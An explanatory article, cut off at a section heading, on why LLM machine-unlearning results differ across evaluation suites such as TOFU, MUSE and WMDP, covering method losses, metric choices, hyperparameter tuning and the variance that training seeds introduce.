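# Why Unlearning Results Rarely Replicate Across Evaluation Suites

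## What unlearning is and how the main test suites score it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. It grew out of privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, which let people demand the deletion of their personal data. Deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text from very large collections of it, have since created other reasons for unlearning. Authors and newspapers object to models that reproduce their work, and safety researchers would like to reduce models' knowledge of how to make biological weapons. Training a new model without the unwanted material would fully satisfy a deletion request, but this usually costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper ways to alter the existing one.

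Researchers have found many unlearning methods, and the papers that introduce them usually report success on some package of test data, questions and metrics, here called a suite. But a method that does well on one suite often does badly on another, or on the same suite under a different metric. Part of the explanation is technical, and part is that people who test "unlearning" do not all mean the same thing by it.

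### Exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and suppression

The original definition of unlearning compares two training histories. The full training data D consists of the forget set F, which is to be removed, and the remaining data R. Training from scratch on R alone produces the retrained model, which many suites treat as the ideal result. Because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, the same data can produce many slightly different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define unlearning as exact when the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on R. Retraining meets this definition by construction, but hardly any other method does for LLMs.

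Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality to a tolerance τ:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\text{unlearned models},\ \text{retrained models}) \le \tau$$

One well-known choice of distance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set of possible outcomes, the probability under one procedure may be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability under the other, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with the procedures swapped. Yoon and colleagues deliberately leave the choice open because several distances are reasonable. Dist can compare the models' weights or their answers to a set of prompts. As a result, two researchers who choose different distances can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

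In practice, nobody measures a distribution over whole LLMs. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of a model, some unlearned and some retrained. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) judged that this would take too much compute for LLMs, so they compared one unlearned model with one retrained model.

Suppression has a different goal. A developer names a topic the model should stop discussing, or a capability it should stop showing, regardless of which documents it came from. There may be no forget set, and so no retrained model to imitate. Where to draw the boundary is a policy decision that training data cannot settle. Yoon and colleagues ask, for example, whether "forget Stephen King" covers his biography, the plots of his novels, or also the films that other people made from them.

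Researchers use the phrase "retain set" for two different things, which causes confusion. It can mean retain training data, the text a method trains on during unlearning to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. It can also mean retain test questions, which measure afterwards how much of that knowledge remains. In TOFU, a suite about invented authors, question-and-answer pairs about the authors the model should remember serve both purposes. In WMDP, a suite about hazardous science, the retain training data are Wikipedia articles and the retain test questions come from exams. Good retain scores on TOFU therefore show that a model kept what it was trained on during unlearning, while good retain scores on WMDP are evidence that it kept knowledge it was not directly trained on during that process.

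### What the methods do to a model

The main methods all continue training the original model, but with a new loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Its usual form is a sum:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and λ sets how much the second part matters. The retain part is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$, averaged over the retain training data, where $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer y given question x. The methods differ mainly in the forget part.

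Gradient ascent simply reverses training on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log p_\theta(y|x)]$$

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it lowers the probability of the recorded answer instead of raising it. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the method can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that utility, the model's performance on everything it was not meant to forget, quickly fell to zero. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse too, while the model began to produce gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. GradDiff (gradient difference) uses the same forget part and adds the retain part, which slows the damage.

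Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts a floor under the loss:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Each NPO training step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight, $2p_\theta^\beta/(p_\theta^\beta+p_{\text{orig}}^\beta)$, where $p_\theta$ is the answer's current probability and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is its probability under the original model. The weight equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.5, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18, so training has little further effect on it. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

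Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, objected to the comparison with the original model. It makes NPO spend effort on answers that the original model barely knew, they argue, and too little on answers it knew well. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison and divides by the answer's length |y| instead:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

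The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ is a margin that Fan and colleagues normally set to zero.

Refusal training gives the model something to say in place of the answer. The simple version, IdkNLL, uses ordinary training on pairs of a forget question and a reply such as "I do not know the answer". IdkDPO borrows from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for teaching models which of two replies people prefer. It treats the refusal as the preferred reply and the true answer $y_f$ as the rejected one:

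$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_{\text{idk}}|x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_f|x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_f|x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the true answer less likely, than in the original model. Maini and colleagues found this loss unstable and used plain training with refusals instead, which they still called "preference optimization". In the TOFU results, that label therefore does not refer to DPO.

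Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the network. Let $\phi_\theta$ be the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer computes as the model reads a text. In the form that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, give for their shared code library, the loss averages two squared distances over the tokens of a text:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert\phi_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2$$

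The vector u is a random direction, and the number c sets how far to push the activations along it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that this target is fixed in advance. Text about the forbidden subject therefore produces activations near the same meaningless point, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The second term keeps activations on the retain training data close to their original values.

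None of these formulas includes the retrained model. They push a model away from what it knew, or towards a refusal or a random point, but nothing in the loss indicates when it matches a model that never saw the data. Training can therefore run too long and push the model past the retrained one, which is over-unlearning, or stop early and leave knowledge behind. The result depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the weight λ, so readers can infer less about the resulting model from the method's name than they might expect.

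Two papers that name the same method may even have used different losses. Dorna and colleagues found one formulation of NPO for TOFU and another for MUSE, a suite about news and books. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, whereas Fan and colleagues combine their forget loss with a retain loss and call the combination SimNPO.

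### What the suites contain

Besides TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, two other suites recur in this literature: RWKU, which concerns real celebrities, and *Who's Harry Potter*, which Eldan and Russinovich introduced in 2023. Their metrics include ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between a model's answer and a reference answer, and membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a text was in its training data. Others are MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation.

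| Suite | What the model should forget | Starting model | Retrained model? | Main metrics | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Llama-2-7B or Phi-1.5, fine-tuned on all 200 authors | Yes | Forget quality (a p-value); model utility | No detectable difference from the retrained model, with utility intact |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Llama-2-7B (news) or ICLM-7B (books), fine-tuned on the texts | Yes | ROUGE for wording and for facts; privacy leakage; ROUGE on retain test questions | Low overlap on forgotten texts; leakage near zero; high overlap on the rest |
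| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B or Yi-34B, off the shelf | No | Multiple-choice accuracy; MMLU; MT-Bench | Accuracy near 25%, the level of guessing, with the other scores intact |
| RWKU | 200 real celebrities | An off-the-shelf LLM | No | Fill-in and open questions, adversarial prompts, membership inference; general ability tests | The model no longer gives the information under these probes |
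| *Who's Harry Potter* | The *Harry Potter* books | An off-the-shelf LLM | No | GPT-4's grades for answers to 300 questions; standard ability tests | Answers no longer show knowledge of the books |

TOFU comes closest to the formal definition. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, so no base model could have been trained on them. They then fine-tuned one copy of the base model on all the authors and another on only those to be retained. The second copy serves as the retrained model, and producing it is practical because it takes only a short fine-tuning run from a common base. Real deletion requests concern pretraining data. The equivalent there would be to repeat pretraining without the deleted data, which would take enormously more compute.

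For each forget question TOFU computes a truth ratio. The numerator is the average probability of five wrong answers and the denominator the probability of a correct answer in new wording, both adjusted for length:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\text{wrong}_i\,|\,q)^{1/|\text{wrong}_i|}}{P(\text{right}\,|\,q)^{1/|\text{right}|}}$$

One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and one of the false answers says she writes romance. A model that learned about Montenegro should assign the false answer a lower probability than the true one, which makes the ratio small. The suite compares the distributions of these ratios for the unlearned and retrained models using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between their cumulative curves. The forget quality is the test's p-value. A high value means the test did not detect a difference,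 which is weaker than showing that there is none, particularly on the smallest split, which has only 40 questions about two authors.

Utility in TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. This mean falls close to zero if any one of the nine does. Maini and colleagues tried four baseline methods, and none passed the usual threshold of p = 0.05 on the smallest forget set, even with ten passes over the data. On larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

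MUSE also has a retrained model, but uses it for only part of the scoring. Its privacy measure runs membership inference on the unlearned and retrained models and reports zero when they match. Its two ROUGE measures treat lower scores as better, down to zero. The retrained model scores well above zero on both, because a model that never read an article can still guess some of the words. In Fan and colleagues' results for the news articles, it scored 20.75 for reproducing the wording and 33.32 for answering questions about the content, against 58.29 and 62.93 for the original model. SimNPO scored 2.34 for wording and 44.84 for content. The wording score is nearly perfect and the content score mediocre if the target is zero, but compared with the retrained model, SimNPO forgot too much of the wording and too little of the content.

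WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures how well a model answers multiple-choice questions after unlearning, without comparing it to a retrained model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had experts write the questions about knowledge that is close to weapons-making but not dangerous to publish. The unlearning method never sees the questions. It trains on biology papers and on cybersecurity documents from GitHub, in the hope that the effect generalises. The software scores each question by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most likely. With a relative of RMU called CUT, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. No one knows whether Zephyr would have scored 29.3% had it never read the biology papers, but WMDP does not require that comparison. The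 size of the suite also differs between versions of the paper, with 4,157 questions in one and 3,668 in the ICML proceedings version, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).

### One refusing model on three suites

The consequences of these choices are easiest to see with a hypothetical model that is identical to the original except that it answers every prompt with "I don't know" and stops. At the first word of a reply, this answer gets nearly all the probability, and the probability of every other first word shrinks by the same factor. The rest of the model is unchanged, so it still has all the original's knowledge.

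On TOFU, this model scores badly on both forget quality and utility. The true answer and the false ones have become less probable by about the same factor and are similar in length, so the truth ratio hardly changes. Forget quality therefore stays close to zero, as it was for the original model. Utility collapses because refusals share almost no words with the right answers about other people, and utility is a harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply.

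On MUSE, it would get the best possible scores for forgetting both the wording and the content of the news articles, far better than the retrained model's, but it would do terribly on the retain test questions. The privacy measure depends on how confidently the model predicts the articles themselves, so it would probably stay near the original model's value of −98.71 and expose the trick.

WMDP would not detect the refusal. The software compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, and because all four have shrunk equally, the same letter still ranks highest. Zephyr-7B would still score 65.5% on biology and 58.5% on MMLU, so it would appear to have lost neither the targeted knowledge nor its general knowledge. Only MT-Bench, which grades actual replies, would show that the model now refuses every request.

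A more sensible approach is to train the model to refuse only on the forget set. Fan and colleagues tested such a model on TOFU with ten authors to forget. Its utility was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the original model, but its forget quality was only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. On MUSE's ROUGE measures, the same strategy could achieve near-perfect forgetting and preserve most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues remark that a model that only says "I don't know" has good forget quality in a certain sense, but it does not by TOFU's definition.

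### How concentrated the testing was in 2024

Researchers in 2024 concentrated their tests on a few suites, which may have kept such quirks from averaging out. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 72 papers from that year in the open-source reading list Awesome LLM Unlearning. In 82% of them, the evaluation consisted of forget questions and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Almost half of the papers used at least one of five datasets: these two, *Who's Harry Potter*, a collection of easily extracted training passages named TDEC, and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Those papers received about 80% of the citations in the set.

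Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the reading list may reflect its curators' taste, and the figures cover a single year. Later remarks are consistent with the figures, though they are not counts. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for LLM unlearning, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls WMDP a "specialized standard" for hazardous knowledge. Dorna and colleagues built their library around TOFU, MUSE and WMDP because these were the most cited and most used.

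Li and colleagues, who designed WMDP, warned that testing on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but Thaker and colleagues name four papers that did so. Papers that use the same suite also don't provide fully independent evidence. Ten papers that report progress on TOFU, for example, all rely on the same invented authors and, if they follow the suite, the same statistical test, so all ten would miss any problem that the test doesn't detect.

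### Is suppression unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues go further and argue that much of this research should not be called "machine unlearning." They would reserve the term for producing a model that is, at least approximately, indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They argue that most evaluations instead test whether the model fails to produce the reference answers to a fixed list of questions. A method that blocks answers will do well on such an evaluation even if it has removed nothing.

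Their criticism applies to some suites more than others. They say TOFU makes the right kind of comparison and MUSE does so in part, through its privacy measure. They classify RWKU and WMDP as tests of suppression. Their complaint about TOFU is that some researchers who use it leave out the retrained model and report only that the forgotten answers no longer appear. Such results gain credibility from TOFU's name, even though the researchers skipped the comparison that would justify it.

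The argument is strongest for skills. A company might train a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and later have to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on the solutions. A model retrained without them would lack this improvement, so the formal definition requires removing it too. No list of questions drawn from the dataset would detect the improvement. Poisoned training data, which an attacker plants to give a model a hidden behaviour, poses the same problem because almost all the harm is in the behaviour rather than the planted texts.

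There is also a good case for suppression, and Yoon and colleagues make much of it themselves. In many deployments, it is enough that users cannot get the private address or the weapons protocol out of the system. Suppression also requires neither access to the original training data, which the people responsible for a model often lack, nor a retraining run they cannot afford. The retrained model is also not always a desirable target. It may invent an answer where it lacks a fact, or still learn the forbidden material from elsewhere in the remaining data.

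Exact unlearning seems to be the wrong standard for hazardous knowledge. A developer who deleted a few thousand virology papers and retrained might end up with a model that had learned the same virology from textbooks. That would be exact unlearning, but the model would be no safer than before, so WMDP is right not to require it. A deletion request does require it, because the person or publisher asked for their data to stop influencing the model. If the data still influences the model but no longer appears in its output, the request has not been met.

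The two camps disagree less than their dispute over the word "unlearning" suggests. Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is valuable, and often sufficient when the only goal is to control outputs. They would also tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each use came with a qualifier and a matching test. They reject claims of deletion when the only evidence is that the model does not disclose the material. A claim of suppression is about what people can get out of a model, so it means little without attacker assumptions, which are the access, data, computation and number of queries that the test allows someone trying to recover the material.

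### Four ways for a result to fail to replicate

Researchers use "does not replicate" for several different events, and these are not equally damaging.

The simplest replication failure is a failed rerun, in which someone repeats the experiment on the same suite, with the same starting model, metric and settings, and gets a different number. The original figure then depended partly on chance, an error or a detail that the paper left out. Fan and colleagues guard against chance by averaging their TOFU results over five random trials. True reruns are rarer than they look, because suites change but keep the same names. Dorna and colleagues gave TOFU new starting models from the Llama 3 family, after users had trouble with the old ones, and replaced its test questions with paraphrases, since the originals had also served as training data. Both changes are sensible, but they mean that a TOFU score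 from their library doesn't measure the same thing as one from the 2024 paper.

A result can also fail under another metric on the same suite, even though the unlearned model hasn't changed. SimNPO's two scores on the MUSE news articles are a small example, and larger comparisons show whole rankings of methods changing with the metric. Such a disagreement doesn't necessarily undermine the original experiment, but it does undermine a summary like "the best unlearning method", which leaves out the metric.

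Switching suites changes several things at once. In TOFU, the model learns the knowledge from a few passes of fine-tuning on 20 questions per author. In WMDP, it learns the knowledge in pretraining, from an unknown number of documents. Reference answers are often a single word in MUSE and full sentences in TOFU, where a model may raise its ROUGE score by reproducing the sentence pattern without the fact. When a method succeeds on one suite and fails on the next, any of these differences could be responsible. Often there are no results from a second suite to compare. RMU's inventors introduced it on WMDP alone, and Dorna and colleagues found that UNDIAL, another method in their library, had no implementation on TOFU, MUSE or WMDP.

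The most serious failures come from stronger tests. The unlearned model and the material to forget stay the same, but the tester tries harder to extract the material, for instance by rewording the questions or by briefly training the model again to see how fast the knowledge returns. If rewording a question is enough, the model still had the knowledge and the first test missed it. Further training alone doesn't show this, because it would teach the facts even to a model that had never seen them. The tester therefore has to give the retrained model the same training and compare the two. If the unlearned model recovers the material faster, it had kept some of it.

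## Running many methods under one protocol

When every paper uses its own model, data and settings, a natural remedy is for one team to run all the methods with those held fixed. Dorna and colleagues did this for eight methods on TOFU, a suite built on invented authors. Their comparison removes many accidental differences between papers, but which method ranks first still depends on how they combine the scores.

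### Eight methods on TOFU

All eight methods started from the same Llama-3.2-1B model, which had learned about all of TOFU's authors. The methods were GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, AltPO, UNDIAL and two refusal methods, IdkNLL and IdkDPO. AltPO works like IdkDPO but trains the model to prefer a plausible false answer instead of a refusal. UNDIAL takes the original model's predictions, lowers the raw score of each word in the answer to be forgotten, and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions.

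Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials and scored the chosen models on ten metrics in three groups. The memorization score combines four measures of how much of the forgotten material the model still shows. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete from the shortest sufficient opening. Exact memorization is the share of words it predicts correctly given all the earlier ones. The other two are the probability of a reworded correct answer and a version of the truth ratio. The team subtracts each measure from 1, so a higher score means the model shows less of the material.

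The privacy score comes from four membership inference tests and is high when the unlearned model behaves on them as the retrained model does. The utility score combines TOFU's own measure with a classifier's judgement of whether answers about the forgotten authors are gibberish. A harmonic mean then joins the three scores:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{memorization}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{privacy}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{utility}}}$$

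They also computed a second overall score from memorization and utility alone.

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall with privacy | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 (recomputed) |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
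| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff's overall score with privacy is:

$$\frac{3}{1/0.97+1/0.003+1/0.79}=\frac{3}{1.03+333.33+1.27}\approx 0.009$$

Without privacy, the huge middle term disappears:

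$$\frac{2}{1/0.97+1/0.79}=\frac{2}{1.03+1.27}\approx 0.87$$

GradDiff moves from last place to first, and SimNPO from first to sixth, although the models are the same in both columns. The ranking also depends on the type of average. With an ordinary average of all three scores, GradDiff would get 0.59 and come second, behind SimNPO at 0.65.

### When the ideal model loses

The retrained model's components are 0.31 for memorization and 0.99 for utility, so its overall score without privacy should be:

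$$\frac{2}{1/0.31+1/0.99}\approx 0.47$$

The paper's second table gives the retrained model's score as 0.58 instead of 0.47. The 0.58 is its score with privacy, so it was probably left over from the first table. Correcting it makes the result odder, because six of the eight methods then beat the retrained model, up from four.

As on MUSE, the retrained model falls short of a perfect forgetting score because it can still guess part of the answers. It was trained on thousands of questions and answers about other invented authors, so it has learned what such answers usually look like. It scores 0.31, and to score higher, a model has to guess worse than one that never saw the forgotten authors.

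The truth ratio, in the version used here, is the probability of a correct answer divided by the summed probabilities of a correct and an incorrect one. A model with no information about an author should give the two answers about equal probability, for a ratio of 0.5. But the memorization score keeps rising as the ratio falls below 0.5, where the correct answer is less probable than the incorrect one. Someone who noticed this could identify the correct answer by choosing the one to which the model gives the lower probability.

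GradDiff's 0.97 is therefore a sign of over-unlearning, and its privacy score of 0.003 confirms that it behaves very differently from the retrained model. But a low privacy score can result from forgetting either too much or too little. IdkNLL's privacy score is only 0.17 because it forgot too little, as its memorization score of 0.08 shows.

### Tuning and the choice of checkpoint

The table contains one model per method. Dorna and colleagues chose each model from the method's tuning trials by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, the score that puts GradDiff first. They then ranked the chosen models by the score that includes privacy. This mismatch may have hurt GradDiff. Suppose one of its gentler trials had scored 0.35 for memorization, 0.60 for privacy and 0.95 for utility. Its overall score with privacy included would have been 0.54, just ahead of SimNPO. The team would have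 discarded it anyway, because without privacy it would have scored 0.51, against 0.87 for the model they kept.

SimNPO's result may have been lucky in the same way. The selection rule favours more forgetting, so the team would have picked any SimNPO trial that forgot much more with little loss of utility. Nobody was aiming for the retrained model's 0.31, and the winning model ended up close to it apparently because its settings took forgetting no further.

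Tuning on privacy as well would remove the mismatch, but this is rarely possible outside an experiment. The privacy metrics require a retrained model for comparison, and a developer who had one could simply deploy it. They also require examples that the model never trained on but that match the forgotten ones in every other respect. The team could produce these for TOFU by rerunning the original GPT-4 prompts, but a newspaper, for example, can't produce a second set of last year's articles. Dorna and colleagues therefore recommend tuning only on what a developer could measure. They see no harm in tuning on the forget set, because the developer knows exactly which data to remove and doesn't need the result to generalise to other data.

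Even giving each method the same number of trials is hard. The settings in the paper's appendix give 27 combinations for NPO, IdkDPO, AltPO, RMU and UNDIAL, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL. The learning rate ranges also differ in width, with UNDIAL's highest rate thirty times its lowest and GradDiff's five times its lowest. A method can do badly because its good settings lie outside the range chosen for it. In slides about the work, Dorna and colleagues call the ranking "highly variable" and say it depends heavily on tuning.

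Other researchers have tried different rules for models that handle images as well as text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that most benchmarks for these models train every method with one shared configuration. In its experiments, many runs without separate tuning lost as much of the knowledge to be kept as of the knowledge to be forgotten, while the strongest methods did much better when tuned separately. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) gives each method the same computing time and keeps the best run. This is a fair comparison for a user with a fixed budget, but methods with slower training steps get fewer of them.

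On one test, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives every method nine runs, usually three learning rates combined with three values of one other setting. It then reports the Pareto frontier rather than a single best run per method. The frontier consists of the runs that no other run beats on both forgetting and utility, so readers can see what each method achieves at the level of utility they need. It still depends on which nine runs the researchers try.

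Tuning matters so much partly because the training loss is a poor guide to the result. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that as TOFU models underwent unlearning, the loss moved steadily in one direction while the test scores improved and then got worse. In ordinary training, a falling loss usually means a better model, at least for a while, but in unlearning, researchers have to test each candidate to see whether it has gone too far. Good settings also transferred poorly to other models and datasets, so the search had to start again.

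The same team showed how much a better search can change a ranking. After seven rounds of tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, GradDiff scored 6.12 on their combined measure of forgetting and retention, and SimNPO scored 6.89. They then averaged the weights of the original model and two GradDiff models that differed only in their random seeds, trying different proportions of each. The best average scored 7.36, so GradDiff overtook tuned SimNPO without any change to its loss. But tuned SimNPO still did much better when another language model graded the quality of the answers, scoring 4.98 to the averaged GradDiff model's 1.02.

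Thorough testing of every candidate is often too expensive. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) puts the cost of a single final evaluation at about $180 in fees for language-model judges, so it tunes on a cheaper score. This is sensible, but it favours methods for which the cheaper score predicts the expensive one.

### The trained model as a source of chance

All the methods in a comparison usually start from one original model, which is partly a product of chance. Training and unlearning each have their own seed, a number that determines the random choices in the run. A different training seed gives a different original model, which may make unlearning easier or harder.

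Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, point out that researchers commonly repeat the unlearning three, five or ten times but train only one original model. To see why this isn't enough, suppose that they train I original models and unlearn each one J times. The score of run j on model i is a sum of three parts:

$$Z_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

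Here μ is the method's average score over all possible seeds. The term $a_i$ is how much original model i tends to raise or lower the score, and its variance across models is $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$. The term $e_{ij}$ is the random variation from a single unlearning run, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$.

Now average the J runs on model i. The luck of the individual runs partly cancels, so its variance falls to $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}/J$. But $a_i$ is the same number in every one of those runs, and averaging a number with itself leaves it unchanged. The average for one model therefore has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}/J$. Averaging over I independently trained models divides all of this by I:

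$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z)=\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

With I = 1, adding unlearning runs cannot bring the variance below $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$. The spread between runs doesn't show this limit, because all the runs share the same $a_i$ and differ only in $e_{ij}$.

Suppose a forgetting score has a standard deviation of 4 points between original models and 2 points between unlearning runs on the same model. The average of ten runs from one model has a variance of 16 + 4/10 = 16.4, so it is typically off by about 4 points. A researcher who looks only at the spread of the ten runs would calculate a standard error of 2/√10, or about 0.6 points. With a thousand runs, the calculated error would shrink to 0.06 points, but the real error would still be about 4. Running unlearning once on each of ten original models takes the same number of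 unlearning runs as the first plan, but the average has a variance of (16 + 4)/10 = 2 and an error of about 1.4 points.

Training costs more than unlearning, so the best plan is often a compromise. For a fixed budget, Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of unlearning runs per original model:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{cost of unlearning}}}$$

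J is rounded up to a whole number. In the example, if training takes 36 times as much compute as unlearning, J is √(0.25 × 36) = 3. The rest of the budget should go to more original models.

Their main experiment used image classifiers, which take little compute to train. They trained 75 original models for each dataset, ran unlearning ten times on each one, and repeated this for several image classes. For UNSIR, a method that uses artificial noise to erase a class, accuracy on the forgotten class had a variance of 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between unlearning runs. A researcher would need 184 original models on average to estimate that accuracy to within one point either way with 95% confidence.

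The most extreme case was SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the remaining data. SSD is deterministic, so repeating it on the same model gives the same result, but across original models the variance was 455, a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. That figure needs some caution because the team had corrected an error in SSD's published code and hadn't tuned the corrected version. The error had also made SSD's results depend on how the data was shuffled, which caused some of the randomness that earlier researchers measured.

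Results can vary more between unlearning runs than between original models. When the task was to remove a subclass, such as one kind of vehicle within a broader group, the Random Labels method had a variance of 43.4 between unlearning runs and 7.2 between original models. Researchers can't tell whether they need more unlearning runs or more original models until they have tried both.

There is less evidence for language models. Lanyon and colleagues trained five Llama-3.2-1B models on TOFU and made each forget two authors. For gradient ascent, among others, the scores for forget quality and utility covered nearly the whole possible range. But they unlearned each model only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the original model from randomness in the unlearning run. More seeds would be practical here, since training each original model took about ten minutes. For WMDP, where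 the hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, a second original model would require a second pretraining run.

### Prompts against fine-tuning

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and instead add input before the question. ICUL adds worked examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question about the forgotten author. SPUL learns a short sequence of artificial input vectors that steer the model away from the forgotten material. These methods were first tested with their own metrics, so their results were hard to compare with those of NPO or RMU.

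Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, ran both kinds of method from one Llama-3.2-3B model trained on TOFU. On the suite's ordinary questions, they obtained these results for forget quality, the p-value from TOFU's comparison with the retrained model:

| Method | 2 authors (40 questions) | 10 authors (200 questions) | 20 authors (400 questions) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
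| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.49–0.50 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.48–0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.48–0.50 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.50 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.45 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.23 |

SPUL looked much better on the original metrics. Its accuracy on the forget set was 64.1%, 60.2% and 59.5% for the three sizes, which suggests that it works about equally well on all of them, whereas forget quality suggests that it fails on the larger two. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based methods degrade sharply as the forget set grows.

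That conclusion doesn't follow from the p-values, because a statistical test detects smaller differences when it has more data. If D is the gap that TOFU's test measures between the two models' truth ratio curves, and n is the number of questions, a standard approximation for small p-values is:

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Solving for D gives the size of the difference without the effect of n. For SPUL, D is about 0.23 with 40 questions, 0.17 with 200 and 0.14 with 400. For ICUL, it is about 0.20, 0.13 and 0.12. By this measure, both methods came closer to the retrained model as the forget set grew, even though their p-values fell sharply. If SPUL's D had stayed at 0.23 with 400 questions, its p-value would have been around one in a billion.

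The ranking still holds after the correction. NPO's gap on the largest forget set is about 0.04, a third of ICUL's. SPUL also has less than half the utility of the fine-tuning methods. The differences between methods are much less certain on the smallest set. With 40 questions, the widest gap must be a multiple of 1/40, so only certain p-values are possible. NPO's p-value of 0.919 corresponds to a gap of 5/40 and RMU's 0.765 to a gap of 6/40, so a single question could account for the difference.

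### Models that handle images

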